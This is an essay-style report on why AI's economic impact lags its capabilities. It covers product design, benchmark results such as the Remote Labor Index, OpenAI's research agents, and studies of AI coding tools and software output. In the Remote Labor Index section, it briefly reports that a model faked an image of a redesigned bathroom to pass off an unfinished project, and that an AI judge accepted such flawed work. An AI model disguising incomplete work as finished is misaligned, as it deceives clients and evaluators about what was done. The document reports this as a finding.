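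A chart in Johnston and colleagues' study shows that OpenAI opened Codex to its free and Go plans at the same time as it launched the Mac app. Some of the new users may have come because they no longer needed a more expensive plan. The models were also improving. The growth fits the missing-product argument, but we can't tell from it how much was due to design rather than price or capability.

People with personal accounts also gave Codex larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of them made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours, by an AI classifier's estimate. By May, the monthly share was 25.6%. More frequent use could explain much of this rise, even if the typical request stayed the same size, because people who make more requests are more likely to include a large one. If one request in 500 were that large, someone who made 10 requests a month would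 have about a 2% chance of making one, and someone who made 150 would have about a 26% chance.

### ChatGPT's simple design

ChatGPT's history is some of the best evidence that design matters, although it is also an obvious counterexample to the argument, because ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users with little more than an empty text box. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recalls that the same basic models had been available for almost a year before ChatGPT came out, through an API that let programmers send requests to them from their own software. His colleague John Schulman adds that standard tests showed no substantial difference in ability, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable".

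Use therefore grew enormously with little change in capability. OpenAI had also trained the model on conversations and let the public use it for free, so the design of the chat box doesn't explain all of the growth. The product was also less accidental than it looked. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* describes a small team of engineers, designers and researchers who worked together on product ideas, aiming for product-market fit.

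The objection still has some force. If such a simple design was enough to attract so many people, good design may not be very scarce. Defenders of the argument can reply that ChatGPT's design got people to try AI but not to use it for much. That reply assumes that typical users don't do more with AI when the same chat box gets a better model, and the evidence for this is weak.

The fourfold growth in text at companies that already had ChatGPT Enterprise is evidence against the argument that design is the bottleneck. Chatterji and colleagues note that ChatGPT produced the overwhelming majority of this text and agents produced little. So people at those companies were doing more with a general chat product. But the figure is a total, so a minority of heavy users could account for most of the growth. ChatGPT also gained features during those months.

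### Whether better models replace products

Better models can make special-purpose software unnecessary. A firm that needed a separate program to summarise contracts a few years ago can now put a contract into a chatbot. Evans's examples of failure may also be out of date. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT how to apply for an Indian visa and found most of its points partly or completely wrong. He treated this as a product problem, but a current model that can search the web and read the official instructions would probably do much better in the same chat box.

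Evans replies in *AI, tools and transformation* that work moves both ways between general tools and specialised software. A firm that hires ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, and AI may let it do so for longer. PwC, which hires thousands, needs everyone to follow the same procedure and someone to be accountable for it. Chatbots will take some tasks from specialised software, but companies will still build dedicated tools for tasks that become frequent and risky.

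That seems right for the 400 invoices, where the firm needs permissions and a record of who approved what. It is less convincing for tasks people do once, such as applying for a visa. No company will build a separate product for every such task, so a better general model may be the only practical way to help with most of them.

Agents might also find uses on their own, which would solve the blank-screen problem. Codex users can already set up a daily briefing with one click, according to Axios. It covers their calendar, important unread emails and anything else the agent decides needs their attention. An agent with access to a clerk's mailbox could notice that she compares invoices with orders every Friday and offer to do it for her.

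A company would still have to let the agent read the mailbox, and someone would have to decide when it may interrupt the user and what it may do without asking. Those are product decisions, but a designer could make them once for thousands of tasks. Evans doubts that a single general interface can replace many specialised products, because exceptions soon come up that need the original screen and a human decision. If agents learn to handle those exceptions, the missing-product argument may apply to chatbots but not to agents.

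### What would refute the argument

Defenders of an unused technology can always say that nobody has built the right product yet. To be testable, the argument needs a standard for a good product that doesn't depend on how many people use it. For example, a product could count as good if trained clerks finish the same work faster with it than by hand, with no more errors.

An experiment could then randomly assign accounts clerks to an older or a newer model, in either a chat box or a purpose-built tool that meets the standard. After three months, the researchers would compare how many invoices the typical clerk in each group reconciled with AI. If the missing-product argument is right, the tool will raise this number with either model, while the newer model will add little in the chat box. The argument would be wrong for that kind of work if the newer model in the chat box raised use as much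 as the tool did, or if clerks mostly ignored the tool despite having permission to use it and plenty of invoices to reconcile.

Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests a second test, which would separate the effect of design from that of teaching. One group of firms would get case studies showing where AI is useful, and another would get finished tools for the same tasks but no case studies. If the first group did just as well, the bottleneck would be knowledge of where to use AI, which firms can get without waiting for anyone to design a product.

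## The rival explanation: models that cannot yet do whole jobs

The explanations so far assume that AI models can already do much more than people ask of them. The rival explanation is that economic effects have lagged little behind capability, because models that do well on benchmarks (standard tests of AI) still can't do most whole jobs. If so, firms that use AI lightly may be using it about as much as its abilities justify. The evidence partly supports this, since models fail at many complete pieces of work even when no employer, regulator or old habit limits their use. But a model can be very useful without being able to replace a worker.

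### Patel's argument from hiring

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for abilities that the models lack. He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. He also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants join a new economy straight away. An AI that learned and worked like a person should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start more without interviewing anyone. Since firms haven't taken on AI workers in large numbers, Patel concludes that the models can't do what people do.

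Firms do hire people quickly, but a new claims handler, unlike an AI system, has a legal right to work, can sign a contract and can offer references. Her employer also knows how people go wrong, and has supervisors and audits to catch tired, careless or dishonest staff. It has much less experience of how AI systems fail. A model's mistakes can also affect more claims. If one of an insurer's 50 handlers misunderstands an exclusion clause, about 2% of its claims are at risk, but 50 copies of one model would all misunderstand it. The insurer could then correct all 50 at once, which it can't do with people. Still, an equally able AI may not be much easier to take on than a person, at least where mistakes are costly.

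Patel's comparison is a stronger argument against the idea that AI must wait for firms to redesign their work. A new hire takes over an existing job, with its existing forms and software. An AI that matched her could do the same, so part of the need for redesign comes from what AI still can't do. For example, when a good handler at an insurer finds two addresses for one customer, she rings someone and asks. The insurer has to clean up duplicate customer records for an AI system partly because the system can't do that.

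His conclusion is also compatible with a capability overhang. He shows that current models aren't equal to human workers, but an overhang requires only that people could get more from the models than they do. If AI could do 40% of a handler's tasks and she used it for 5%, no employer would replace her with it, yet most of its ability would go unused.

Patel also compares AI companies' revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, and he put the revenue at about one ten-thousandth of those wages. That estimate is too low for 2026. One ten-thousandth of $40 trillion is $4 billion, and ChatGPT's subscriptions alone probably bring in several times as much. Very capable models could also bring in little revenue, because competition pushes prices down. If a model did an $80,000 job for $2,000, replacing every such worker would earn the AI companies only 2.5%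 of the wages.

He admits that he has had to revise his standard. If he had seen Gemini 3 (Google, late 2025) in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He now thinks knowledge work involves more than he realised. That is a reasonable response to being wrong, but it carries the same risk as the J-curve. If he always treats low revenue as proof that some ability is missing, no amount of inertia could count against the theory.

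Other writers accept that models are very capable and still expect slow effects. The blogger daveshap replies to Patel that "the inertia of the enterprise" is now the limit, rather than the model's intelligence, but does not show that this explanation is correct. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and says his view is not based on pessimism about the models. Choosing between these positions requires evidence about what the models fail at.

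### Reliability over many steps

Several shortfalls could keep a model from doing a whole job. It may be too unreliable to finish a long chain of actions without leaving a mistake in it. It may not learn from experience, so its hundredth week on a job goes no better than its first. It may lack knowledge of the workplace, such as which supplier always invoices late. Or it may lack judgement where success is hard to check, as when an insurer decides whether to make a goodwill payment to an angry customer.

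Reliability is the easiest of these to calculate. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

P(whole job succeeds) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and 100 steps about 13% of the time. To complete 20 steps without a mistake 95% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

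Error correction changes this considerably. If the agent, or someone checking its work, fixes a share c of the mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c).

| Mistakes caught and repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 82% | 37% |
| Four in five | 92% | 67% |

An agent that repairs four in five of its mistakes can do a job five times as long as an agent that repairs none, with the same chance of success. This may be why agents can improve suddenly at long jobs even when their accuracy on single steps has hardly changed.

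Assuming that errors are independent usually makes the estimated success rate too low. Suppose an agent handles 98 out of 100 claims perfectly and gets every step of the other two wrong. Its accuracy per step and its success rate on whole claims are both 98%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases, so the true success rate for a 20-step claim probably lies between 67% and 98%.

The analyst firm Signal65 found that a model that completed 98.6% of single jobs finished about 90% of five-step workflows for IT professionals. If each step succeeded 98.6% of the time, about 93% of the workflows would be finished. The steps in which the model had to retrieve information account for the rest of the loss. Signal65 adds that even with a 98.6% success rate, a firm running 10,000 single jobs a month would have about 140 failures for someone to catch.

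Agents have done much worse at long jobs that involve several programs. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Its simulated websites include one for insurance claims. The best agent in mid-2026 completed 20.6% of the tasks, though it scored 54.8% with partial credit. Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, and agents had most trouble when they had to keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting information or adapt to changed requirements, as staff in a claims office constantly must.

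The score will probably rise quickly. On the first version of the test, where the median task took two minutes, the best models scored about 30% in July 2025 and about 75% a year later. The half-finished work matters more here, because someone still has to find what is missing or wrong.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the most important missing ability is learning from experience. He was already calling its absence a "huge bottleneck" in a June 2025 essay. His example comes from a dinner where a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel agrees, but objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the biologist has a hundred other small tasks like it. Nobody will build a training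 programme for each of them, he argues, whereas a new human assistant picks them up from a few corrections.

Patel sees support for this in AI companies' spending on elaborate practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that the companies wouldn't pay for them if they expected models to learn such skills at work. This inference is weak on its own, because it may be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts that for browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company.

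Skills, the reusable instructions for agents, are a partial substitute, because someone can add each correction as a rule. Suppose each rule takes 30 minutes to write and test, and saves five minutes each time it applies. A rule that applies once a week recovers that time in six weeks, but one that applies twice a year takes three years. A human handler remembers both corrections without that extra work. A large firm would recover the time sooner, since 50 agents can share one rule. The calculation would also change if agents wrote reliable rules for themselves.

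An AI's lack of knowledge about a workplace is only partly a limit on its ability, because a new worker would lack that knowledge too. If a capable temp would also fail with the same files and instructions, the firm hasn't supplied what the job requires, and the problem belongs with connecting systems and granting access. But the AI lacks an ability the temp has if the temp would succeed after asking two questions.

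Patel expects AI's ability to learn on the job to develop gradually, and he thinks AI's economic effects will arrive roughly when its abilities do. In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would release early versions of on-the-job learning within a year and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also predicted that AI revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, even though AI would not have automated all knowledge work by then.

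### Judgement where success is hard to check

Models learn fastest where a computer can score the result. In programming, for example, a model can attempt thousands of problems and train on the solutions that pass the tests. A computer can't score a research question or a goodwill payment in the same way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so the result shows that the agents fell short of a demanding standard, not that they did worse than the average researcher.

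The three also believe that organisations limit AI's effects more than capability does. Both explanations can be true, because models might be poor at open-ended work while firms are slow to use them even for work that can be checked.

### The Remote Labor Index

The best test of the rival explanation would give models complete jobs and remove every obstacle an employer might create. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought samples of past work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and about $630.

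Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. No manager has to approve anything, and the files contain what the professional needed, so institutional inertia, access rights and unwritten workplace knowledge can't explain a failure.

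In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on the lower-paid projects. Evaluators called 46% of the results poor and 36% incomplete. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Redesigning the client's business would not have fixed these failures, because the agents had not done the job.

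Progress since then has been very fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest result.

| | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

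Better models explain only part of the gain. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that agents in the original tests could spend at most $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. This supports the missing-product argument a little, since some of the gain came from what people built around the model.

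The index also shows how badly other benchmarks can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 99.9% on a set of interactive puzzles and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's table puts the same model at about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Sarma and colleagues note that the best models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years, and that test material sometimes leaks into training data. But the gap here can be explained without leaks, because solving short, well-specified problems is different work from producing a floor plan for a client.

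The results complicate the argument that errors compound with each step of a project, because models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. The hours a person needs are a poor measure of how many steps an AI needs. An image generator may produce in one request an illustration that would take an artist a day, yet the models could not transcribe a short piece of music.

Automatic error correction also seems to have limits. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it passed should have failed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. A client who can't use the professional's software might miss it too.

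The index overstates AI's ability to do whole jobs because it leaves out physical work, teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client, which takes up much of many jobs. But it also understates how useful AI can be, because it counts a nearly finished project as a failure even if a professional could complete it in an hour.

### Whether use rose in step

If models' lack of ability were the main obstacle, use should have grown as they improved. The best score on the index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. Over roughly the same period, daily use among American employees grew by about 60%, and reported time savings grew by only a fifth. Codex's weekly users, however, increased more than sixfold in four months. So use of the tools that had improved most did grow quickly, but too few people used them to shift the averages.

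A smooth response was never likely, however, because an unreliable worker is worth little until its success rate passes a threshold. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project. The client could try AI first, at a cost of $100 for the attempt and $60 of her time to check it, and hire the freelancer if it fails. This pays if

chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of the attempt + cost of checking

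To break even, she needs a 160/600 chance of success, or about 27%. With Fable 5's 15.8% chance, she would lose an average of $65 per attempt, and with Fable 5.2's 41.3%, she would gain $88. On those assumptions, AI became worth trying only in November 2026, despite a year of rapid progress. On a $200 project, the index's median, she would need an 80% chance, so she would still do better to go straight to the freelancer. Success rates vary widely between projects, however, and a client who wanted vocals separated from a recording could have used AI profitably in 2025.

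Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so official statistics can't yet show any effect. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the model's result on the index as proof that it can do things that were impossible before, but doubts that it is noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Many users may therefore see no reason to change what they do. Freelance platforms should offer an early test. If spending on human freelancers holds up through 2027 in the categories where AI now succeeds, lack of ability will be a much less convincing explanation.

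### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers a workplace where people want to use agents and have few obstacles. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%.

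Even at OpenAI, agents couldn't finish most of these tasks alone. The company's reluctance can't explain that, so the study is good evidence that the agents lack some of the necessary abilities. The improvement since March is harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. An agent that succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones will score 80% if it gets only easy tasks and 50% if it gets equal numbers of both. The success rate could understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as their trust grows, or overstate it if they learn to avoid hopeless requests. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

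Success also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents working unaided succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model learns), but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A computer can test such code, so the difficulty of checking work can't fully explain the failures. Perhaps the code has to fit a large existing system that agents don't understand well enough.

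Human help remained important on longer work. The Rundown AI points out that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed intervention, and that the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still calls people "central to AI development".

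Yet the researchers use these imperfect agents heavily. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and some of the recent growth came from a shift to more expensive models. But in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Evidently, an agent that fails half the time is still very useful to people who can recognise a failed attempt and have it try again.

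OpenAI's heavy use of AI is hard to reconcile with the idea that other firms use AI lightly only because it can't do whole jobs, since it can't do whole jobs at OpenAI either. AI research may suit agents unusually well, but OpenAI's lawyers also rely on Codex far more than lawyers elsewhere do, although both groups could use the same agent.

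## Software development as a test of the explanations

Software development is a good test of the explanations because most of the suggested obstacles to using AI are small there. Models are strong at programming, and a computer can often check their work by running it. Programmers have AI products built for their job, and they change tools readily. They have adopted AI faster than people in almost any other occupation and now produce far more code. But the amount of finished software has risen much less, and the use of new consumer apps doesn't seem to have risen at all.

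Programming also produces unusually detailed records. Millions of programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website that logs each stage of the work. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a request for colleagues to check changes and add them to the main version of the code. A release is a version packaged for users. Researchers can compare these stages to see where a gain from AI is lost, which would be much harder in a claims office.

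### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction for software development |
|---|---|
| Complementary investment | Gains grow over months or years as people learn and firms redesign their work, perhaps after a dip |
| Institutional inertia | Firms are slow to use AI even where it pays, and slow to change the steps around it |
| Switching costs | Programmers adopt early, because a coding tool is cheap to try and its output is easy to test |
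| Habit | Use is heavy, because programmers often change tools anyway |
| Missing product | Use is heavy and grows with each better tool |
| Lack of ability | Gains jump when models improve and stay small on work that models do badly |

Output is a better test of the explanations than use, because several of them predict heavy use. If low use were the only thing delaying AI's economic effects, output should rise about as much as activity once programmers use AI for most of their work.

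### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. In early 2025, companies began to offer agents that take a written request, edit several files, run the code and correct their mistakes while the programmer watches. Since May 2025, programmers have also been able to assign a task on GitHub to an agent that works alone on a remote computer and submits a pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work as either kind of agent.

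*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily. Fewer use agents daily, but that share rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Over the same period, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual surveys are self-selected, so they may not be typical. Even so, 70% is far above the 16% of all American employees who use AI daily.

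Spending has grown quickly too. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies share 70% of that market. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). By August its growth had slowed to 5.2% in four weeks, partly because most of the developers who were easy to convert already used it. At that rate, revenue would still nearly double in a year. These figures show that businesses will pay for a tool that suits their work, but they don't measure how much more software businesses get for the money.

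### METR's trials with experienced programmers

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that the tools slowed programmers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for METR and asked them to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average.

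The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown figure is out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because the best estimates of the time American workers save with AI also rely on what workers report.

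METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

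One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has two tasks like that, and eight others that each take 9 hours with AI and 10 without. AI cuts her total time from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If she doesn't submit the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial measures a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took.

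The programmers' refusal to give up AI shows that they like it, but not that it makes them much faster, since those in the first trial liked it even though it slowed them down. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found that studies reported benefits more often when they relied on people's perceptions than when they used objective measurements.

AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day. If the chart wasn't important enough for the researcher to have ever spent a day on it, the time saved overstates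 AI's contribution.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early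 2026. Better models may have caused some of it, so AI's full effect could be anywhere from a factor of 1.5 to 2.09.

The result is less certain than those figures suggest, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though both probably understate an effect that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive people may find more uses for AI.

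The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. That fits the METR trial, where experienced developers struggled to benefit from AI in large, mature projects.

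The extra work created a queue for reviewers. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviews covered 84%, up from 19%. The company sped up the writing of code partly by having people review a smaller share of it.

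Quality didn't noticeably suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, but that measure would miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to change later. Less human review may be a wider trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, although the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the rate was below 30%.

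### From code to software that people use

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to releases, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives rounded figures for the increase after 21 to 30 weeks. The totals sum the effects of the three generations of tools.

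| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

People may adopt a coding tool as they start a busy period, which would make any tool appear to increase their output. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so it can run on different computers, raised them by 23%. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of AI's effect.

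The fall from 179% to 30% probably exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. Each percentage is an average of individual changes, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to 90%. The release figure also leaves out autonomous agents, and it covers only people who had released something shortly before adopting AI, so it misses anyone who published a first app with AI's help. Still, the effect of autocomplete, which the study could measure at every stage, also shrinks from lines of code to releases.

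The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, to about 13,000 a month. On Google's Play Store, new apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. But in all three stores, the total number of ratings or downloads for each month's new releases in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

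Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people don't have time for more apps, however good they are. Their data also leave out software that companies sell to other businesses or build for their own use, such as an insurer's new claims system, which would never appear in an app store. A lot of the benefit could be in this software.

### Why gains shrink along the chain

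A little arithmetic shows why speeding up one step has a limited effect. If a step takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, then

output multiple = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time from idea to release, and AI makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 6% of the original time and the whole process takes 76%, so a team that uses the saved time for more projects can finish about 32% more projects. If coding became instant, the process would still take 70% of the original time, and output would rise by about 43%. These shares are hypothetical, and neither study explains its results this way. The 32% is close to the measured rise in releases only by coincidence.

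The other 70% of the time goes to work that faster coding doesn't speed up. Someone has to decide what to build, which can mean weeks of talking to customers who disagree. Colleagues review the code, and testers try it on old phones and with badly filled-in forms. The team then has to release the product without breaking anything for existing users, and find people who want it.

Some of these steps may get slower. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to approval. If review made up 20% of the original time in the example and took a fifth longer, the gain would fall from 32% to 25%.

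Demirer and colleagues use a different model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by G, the next stage's output is multiplied by

(θ × G^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The low σ means extra code is a poor substitute for the people who check and assemble it. With these values, autocomplete's 228% increase in code raises releases by about 9%, and even unlimited code would raise them by less than 10%.

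The model implies that writing code even faster would achieve almost nothing unless the later stages also improved. This is probably an overstatement, because the model holds human effort at those stages fixed, whereas a real team could move people from coding to review. The researchers also fitted it to only five results and call it highly stylised. But the model helps explain why agents increase releases more than autocomplete does. Besides writing code, agents help assemble it into commits and pull requests, and their effects on those stages were larger than the model would predict from extra code alone.

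### How well the predictions held up

Programmers use AI heavily, as we would expect if habit, switching costs and missing products hold it back elsewhere. We can't tell from software which of these matters most, because all three obstacles are small there. But software is evidence against the strongest form of the missing-product argument, because even with an excellent product, output may not rise as much as activity.

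Inertia explains little at the company that He and colleagues studied. Its management wanted the change, paid for it and moved much of the reviewing to AI within months, yet doubling pull requests still took most of a year. Announcing the change made little difference. The gains came as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. But a company this enthusiastic about AI is a poor guide to inertia at other companies.

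The two studies disagree about whether the gains come from learning or from better models. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. After new models came out, AI users didn't gain more than non-users. This supports the complementary investment explanation, although there was no sign of the dip that a J-curve would predict. Demirer and colleagues followed early adopters of Claude Code and found that their gains levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. This suggests that the limits of earlier models had held them back.

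Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on this point than He and colleagues. By the last release that He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI, too few for a reliable comparison. Their method also can't detect an improvement that reached everyone in the same month. But better models and learning can both matter, and people may need practice to get the most from a better model. Models' remaining weaknesses also matter, given the small gains in older code and OpenAI's finding that its agents fail at many research tasks.

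Good products and willing users can therefore bring fast adoption, but final output rises less than activity. A 30% increase in releases would still be a very large gain if the extra releases were as useful as the old ones, but the app stores give some reason to doubt that they are.

### Law, medicine and administration

Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply outside software, where AI is further advanced than in any other field. Other professions will probably adopt AI more slowly. A programmer can test code in seconds and undo a bad change, but a lawyer can't run an argument to see if it works, and a doctor can't undo a missed diagnosis. Checking AI's work in these professions should therefore take up more of the time it saves.

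In any kind of work, the overall gain from AI depends on how much of the work it can speed up. If writing notes took 20% of a doctor's time, instant notes would allow at most 25% more appointments. A lawyer who drafts contracts instantly still has to wait for the other side to read them and for her client to decide.

Some administrative work could gain more from AI than software development has. If routine paperwork took 60% of the staff's time at a licensing office and AI did it instantly, the office could process two and a half times as many applications. This assumes that nobody would need to check the AI's work and that enough applications would arrive to fill the freed time.

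## Whether better AI can get round the slow parts

Forecasters who agree that AI will keep improving quickly still disagree about whether the economy will keep lagging behind it. Some expect people, organisations and laws to limit the pace of change for decades. Others think that sufficiently capable AI will handle integration and reorganisation itself, or let new firms replace the old ones. Better AI can probably shorten many delays inside firms. It will help less with delays outside them, such as clinical trials and building permits, although governments could change some of the rules involved.

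### The case that the lag will last

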